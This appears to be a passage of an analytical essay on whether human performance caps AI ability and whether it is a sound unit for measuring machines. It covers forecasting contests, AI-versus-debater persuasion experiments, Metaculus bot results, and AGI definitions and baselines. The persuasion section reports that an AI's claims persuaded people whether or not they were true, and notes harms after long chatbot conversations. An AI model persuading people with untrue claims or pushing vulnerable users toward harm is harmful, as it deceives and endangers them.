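People also differ too much in how well they forecast world events for everyone to be near a limit. The same article describes research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues on superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

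Sotala adds a reason why experts might fall short even where events are fairly predictable. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters, test pilots and accountants tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts tend to perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, but intelligence analysts often don't. If poor feedback holds the analysts back, something with better feedback could outdo them.

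### A prediction from 2025

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor disagree in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines beat people at chess, but attribute this mainly to speed. They think that chance produces a high "irreducible error" in many other areas, and that people are already close to that limit.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that speed wasn't the obstacle to predicting protein shapes. Accuracy had been stuck at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier results came largely from other computer programs, so this doesn't really compare people with a machine. But it does show that accuracy can plateau for a long time without having reached its limit.

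Narayanan and Kapoor named two areas where others could test their view. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

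A reader who quoted this passage on the authors' newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, suggested another reason to believe it. When people notice that something is getting in the way of their goals, they work out what it is and change what they do, which makes them harder to predict or steer. But human forecasters and persuaders face the same difficulty, so this is no reason to expect that AI won't do better than they do.

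### World champions against chatbots

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

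| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. They had eight hours to practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they were still about 4 points behind it.

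However, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and claims seemed to help whether or not they were true. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from how much it could say, and there is no sign that it chose better arguments. It might have no lead in a courtroom or on a doorstep, where both sides have to talk at the speed of speech.

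The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These three experiments measured opinions, but the prediction was about actions. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained, when discussing an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, that a test like this wouldn't count because people often give to charity voluntarily. The canvassers also worked alone, and the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, so the experiment didn't compare the AI with a team or with people using simple tools.

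*AI is Not Normal Technology* considers the prediction about persuasion close to refuted, and cites suicides and an attempted assassination that followed long conversations with chatbots. But nobody has compared the chatbots with trained people trying to do the same thing, and it is hard to know what the people involved would have done otherwise. The prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it is therefore still untested. Their reason for it looks much weaker, because experts lost by 4 or 5 points to something that simply wrote more, which could not have happened if they were already near the limit of persuasion.

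### Forecasters against bots

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he built it in under 150 hours. Entrants made forecasts up to four months ahead on topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

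A win in the cup doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions, because anyone can enter and the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

Metaculus runs a stricter test in which a team of its professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

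| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot, but within about a year the bots had gone from losing badly against a trained team to matching one.

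A second comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although teams do better. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the newer systems may be copying prices too. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable, and the first concerns one of the conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor set.

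Some researchers have claimed that AI outright beats people at forecasting, based on tests that use questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these claims, because information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads.

Election forecasting, the example Narayanan and Kapoor chose, has had little direct testing. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, with one race still undecided. The margin was narrow, and no AI system took part.

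The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a team of trained people. But we would see a tie either if people were near the limit or if improving machines were just now passing them. The next few seasons should help show which is happening. If the bots stay level with the professionals for years while improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about irreducible error.

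There are reasons to expect the bots to pull ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. For one question, his company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Developers can also give a bot only the information available before a past event, let it forecast, and repeat this with different instructions as often as they like. People can't forget what happened and try again, so bots can get much more of the feedback that Shanteau's analysts lack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI already equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but that experts still put it behind superforecasters on conditional questions, which policymakers often need answered. An example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

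### Learning from human writing

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their successes are partly human successes. This doesn't affect step 5, which is about whether engineers can build better minds, whatever they build them from. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a new theorem gets credit for it even though she learned algebra at school.

A machine trained on human work can become better than the people it learned from. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games between weak players, none with a rating above 1000, and the model played at about 1500. This is probably because players make different mistakes but tend to agree on good moves, so a model that picks the most popular move avoids many of the mistakes. If 25 players each find the right move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will find it about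 85% of the time.

This method has a limit, because a majority can't choose a move that none of its members would consider. To go further, a machine needs feedback on which of its own attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero got this by playing against itself, and a model that practises mathematics can get it when a computer can check the answers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that even a machine no cleverer than people could run as a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working together at machine speed. That would be an extraordinary advantage, but one of speed and numbers, like the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found in persuasion. It would help most where the copies could tell which of their ideas were right. In open-ended research, that often takes an expert's judgement or a slow experiment, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had no quick way to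 learn that the original authors would reject their work.

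## Is human performance a sound unit for measuring machines?

In the 1780s James Watt set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute. A real horse can produce nearly fifteen times that in a short burst, but this doesn't matter because engines can be rated without a horse. Human performance has no such fixed value. Comparing a machine with people on a new task requires testing people, and the result depends a good deal on which people are tested and how. So step 6 of the argument from training, the claim that human cognition is not a meaningful standard for intelligence, is worth considering even for someone who accepts that a unit of measurement need not be an upper limit.

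### Which people?

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could do nearly any job that needs human intelligence. Later definitions mostly compare AI with human performance instead of the brain. OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person, the average person, or everyone together.

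Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, made the comparison more precise by dividing it into levels.

| Level | Performance needed on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
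| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a machine's written English would be compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, because nearly everyone on Earth knows no Finnish, and a program that writes it clumsily already does better than they do. But it makes the standard depend on how much training skilled people have had, which is many years for the median surgeon and may be only a weekend for the median person who can juggle.

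In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead use a single reference person, a "well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of mental tests, and made each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57.

The phrase "well-educated" makes schooling part of the human standard. Schools teach much of what three of the ten abilities cover: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for these but only 28 of the 70 points for the rest. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which people have without schooling. A standard based on an unschooled adult would have left out most of what the model did best.

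Full marks also require more than most graduates could manage. The tests cover calculus, the geometry of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested.

Schooling also changes the unit over time. If average intelligence scores rose by 30 points between 1909 and 2013, a machine that matched the average person of 2013 would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1909, ahead of roughly 98% of people. A machine's percentile therefore needs to be reported with the date and place of the population it is compared with.

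### What changes a human baseline

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on a test that AI systems also take. Burnell and colleagues recommend a large sample of adults who have all finished upper secondary school and are otherwise representative of the population. Participants should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine.

Practice can change the result enormously. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who could at first repeat about seven digits, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. His memory for letters had hardly improved. A machine that remembers 40 digits is therefore far above the human level or far below it, depending on whether the person it is compared with has had this much practice.

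Whether humans or machines score higher can depend on how much time they are given. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A test with only one time limit would have missed this reversal. Those agents are now old, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

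The comparison also depends on which tools are allowed. Burnell and colleagues note that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. But taking tools away doesn't always make the comparison fairer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It makes little sense to compare one with a person driving without modern safety equipment, because hardly anyone will be choosing between those two.

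In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims that a model was "superhuman", and wrote a checklist for improving them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Without these details a reader can't tell whether a model beat working virologists or a few students.

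### When human level is both 60% and 100%

Even a carefully made baseline can give two very different figures for the human level. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per puzzle solved.

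These people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, close to the 60% average that ARC Prize has publicised. On the puzzles that reached the final test, the figure was 66%, or 75% when the researchers grouped results by puzzle. But each of those puzzles was solved by at least two people, so ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of them.

There is no contradiction between these figures. Suppose eight people try each puzzle, and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

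$$1 - 0.4^8 - 8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^7 \approx 0.99$$

so nearly every puzzle would qualify, although the average person would fail four in ten. The researchers also dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people solved, which guaranteed the 100%. The lower figure has its own oddity. They counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt, and the bonus gave people a reason to skip a hard puzzle and try an easier one, so the average probably understates what people could have done with patience.

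A machine that scores 80% has therefore beaten the average test-taker but still fails a fifth of the puzzles, all of which ordinary people have solved. Whether "human level" should mean the average score or 100% depends on the question. An employer choosing between one person and one machine would use the average, while someone asking whether the puzzles need a kind of thinking that machines lack would use 100%.

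The first version of the test had the same problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that its original human scores, 97% and 98%, came from two people. In a much larger online study, *H-ARC* (2024), individuals averaged about 64% on the harder public puzzles. Yet when the easier set is included, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a hidden set of puzzles, so it seemed to have passed the average online participant but not the two original testers. This comparison is rough because the sets of puzzles differed, but using the same puzzles would not have settled which people to compare the model with.

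### Measuring tasks in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses people differently, to measure the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks, ranging from very short to many hours long, and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. It isn't how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

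To find the horizon, they fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 1, a model with that horizon would complete 80% of the tasks that take people 27 minutes and 20% of those that take them over seven hours.

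The time horizon, which measures the tasks a machine can complete by how long they take people, is the closest anyone has come to a human equivalent of horsepower. Because it is measured in hours, it can keep doubling, whereas a percentile can't rise above 100. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR later reported faster growth since 2024.

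The unit still depends on whose hours METR counts. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in unfamiliar code as the people who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon based on outsiders' times might therefore have a horizon of only a few minutes based on maintainers' times. The usual times also omit people who gave up.

The bigger difficulty is measuring the most capable models. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has few tasks that long, and it has timed humans on only some of them, so it relies on estimates for the rest.

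Suppose a model completes 80% of the longest tasks, which take people 16 hours. Its horizon must be longer than that, so it has to be extrapolated from the curve. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, the horizon is 64 hours, but if β is 0.7, it is about 116, so a small change in slope nearly doubles the result. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but timing a month-long task means paying several specialists for a month each, knowing that some will fail. By the time they finished, the models would have improved again. By contrast, Watt could rate a larger engine in horsepower without hiring more horses.

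### Uneven abilities

A single level of ability describes people fairly well because their abilities tend to go together. We can safely assume that someone who passes a hard law exam can also follow a recipe and remember what she did yesterday. This tendency underlies *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on *g*.

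Machine abilities are much less even than human ones, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, in the same year that a model solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. If a machine ever matches people at the skills where they are strongest and it is weakest, it will already be far ahead of them at most others, so it may never be at "the human level" overall.

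The unevenness also exists between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better than those who didn't. On another business problem, which required checking figures against interview notes, about 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The consultants could not easily tell in advance which tasks AI would help with. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that people can often compensate for a weakness once they notice it, as when a student who procrastinates gets a bad mark and tries harder. Because we are used to people, we often wrongly expect the same of a machine.

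An average over many abilities hides the differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory behind the ten abilities is older than the debate about AI, but the equal weights are a choice, and changing them would change the score.

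*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalize severe weaknesses. For example, one system might score 50 on every ability, while another scores 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 50, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, is 50 for the first and 0 for the second. The paper proposes calculating a series of averages, from lenient to strict, and combining them.

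But a geometric mean can be too strict. A totally blind mathematician would score 0 for visual processing, and so 0 overall, yet few would doubt that she is generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues would avoid averaging by reporting a profile, with a separate percentile for each of ten faculties, including attention, memory and social cognition. A reader could then see a weakness and decide whether it matters for the job.

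A profile is reliable only if its tests are, and a test that works for people can measure something else in a machine. When a child misspells a word, she probably hasn't learned it. A language model may have trouble naming the letters in a word it uses perfectly, because it receives text in chunks that usually contain several letters. Morris and colleagues therefore warn researchers to check that psychological tests are valid for machines before relying on them. Tests designed for machines often have problems too. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged very few of them rigorous.

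### How wide is the human range?

People differ so much that the human level is a range, and forecasters have disagreed about how long machines will take to cross it. One popular argument is that it will take almost no time, because the slowest and cleverest people have nearly identical brains, so the difference in their intelligence must be tiny compared with the differences among possible minds. On this view, a machine that catches up with the slowest person would soon overtake the cleverest.

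In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published by the forecasting project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) argues that this doesn't follow. Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. Mending the tank takes an afternoon because the fast design already exists. But an inventor whose first home-made car crawls at the same speed may be two centuries of design work away from a rocket car.

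Grace suggests that people may differ in a similar way. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations, which keep appearing while selection slowly removes them, there would always be a wide range of ability. Its width would depend on how fast mutations appear and how strongly selection acts against them, so we could not infer from it how hard it is for an engineer to take a machine from the bottom of the range to the top.

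A reader objected that computers, too, might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that the best AI of the day is the best design anyone has, not a damaged copy of a better one. That reply seems too strong for present systems, since developers can often improve a model without a new design by training it or letting it think for longer. But Grace's main claim requires only that the similarity of human brains doesn't guarantee AI will cross the human range quickly.

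Percentiles of human ability are a poor unit for measuring machine progress, because ten percentiles can correspond to decades of engineering in one field and a few months in another. In 1967 the program Mac Hack VI played in human chess tournaments at about the level of a weak club player, and it took another 30 years for a machine to beat the world champion in a match. Forecasting bots on Metaculus, by contrast, took about a year to go from losing badly against the site's professional forecasters to matching them.

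### Why people are still useful

The best reason to keep comparing machines with people is that people want to know the answer. A hospital considering a program to read X-rays needs to know whether it misses more tumours than the radiologists do. A perfect program would be better, but none is available. The comparison is just as informative if radiologists need ten years of training and make many mistakes, because patients face those mistakes now. In this case, the hospital's measurements have to include the weaknesses in steps 1 and 2.

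People also decide which tasks matter. Morris and colleagues want tests to consist of things that people value, including art and social life as well as paid work. Without this kind of restriction, a machine could score well on tasks nobody cares about. And people are the only example of broad ability that anyone has studied in detail, so psychologists already have a list of abilities to check. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from the list, such as sensing distances with lasers. Still, GPT-5 did so well on exams that its lack of long-term memory would have been easier to overlook without the list.

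Step 6 is therefore false for comparisons that name a task, a group of people and the conditions. It is closer to the truth for "human-level intelligence" as a single point on a scale, because people vary widely, machines' abilities are uneven, and human performance partly reflects schooling, all of which make that point imprecise. This problem has little to do with how well the brain was designed, since even if people were ten times better at arithmetic and logic, they would still differ from one another and machines would still have a different pattern of strengths.

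### Measures that don't start from people

A measure that didn't refer to people would avoid most of these problems. The main candidates are learning speed, success across all possible environments, and economic value.

| Measure | Can anyone calculate it? | Does it depend on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | No | Yes, in the choice and weighting of tasks |
| Moves needed in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes, it divides by the human number |
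| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Only roughly | No |
| Economic value | Roughly | Yes, through wages and prices |

Measures of learning speed show how hard it is to avoid comparing machines with people. Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't refer to human performance, but nobody can compute it. To get a usable score, ARC Prize counted moves and compared them with people's. A raw count would mean little, because 200 moves may be quick for one game and very slow for another. *ARC-AGI-3* defines general intelligence as learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

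Universal intelligence is independent of people, and it can be estimated. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated it by generating short random programs, using each as an environment, and averaging the rewards an agent earned. Their method ranked several simple learning programs in a plausible order. But a random program is a strange environment, and no one has shown that doing well in thousands of them predicts whether a system can run a shop or diagnose a disease.

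Economic value is closer to what companies care about. Fletcher and Khan describe a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an AI passes if an employer would hire it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Mann would count AI as "transformative" once it passes the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to count, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Morris and colleagues add that a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons.

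Prices also change when machines take over a task. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and armies paid people, called computers, to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do this work so cheaply that nobody would pay a person to do it. A measure based on today's wages would therefore give a machine almost no credit for arithmetic, even though it is the school skill in which machines have the largest lead over people.
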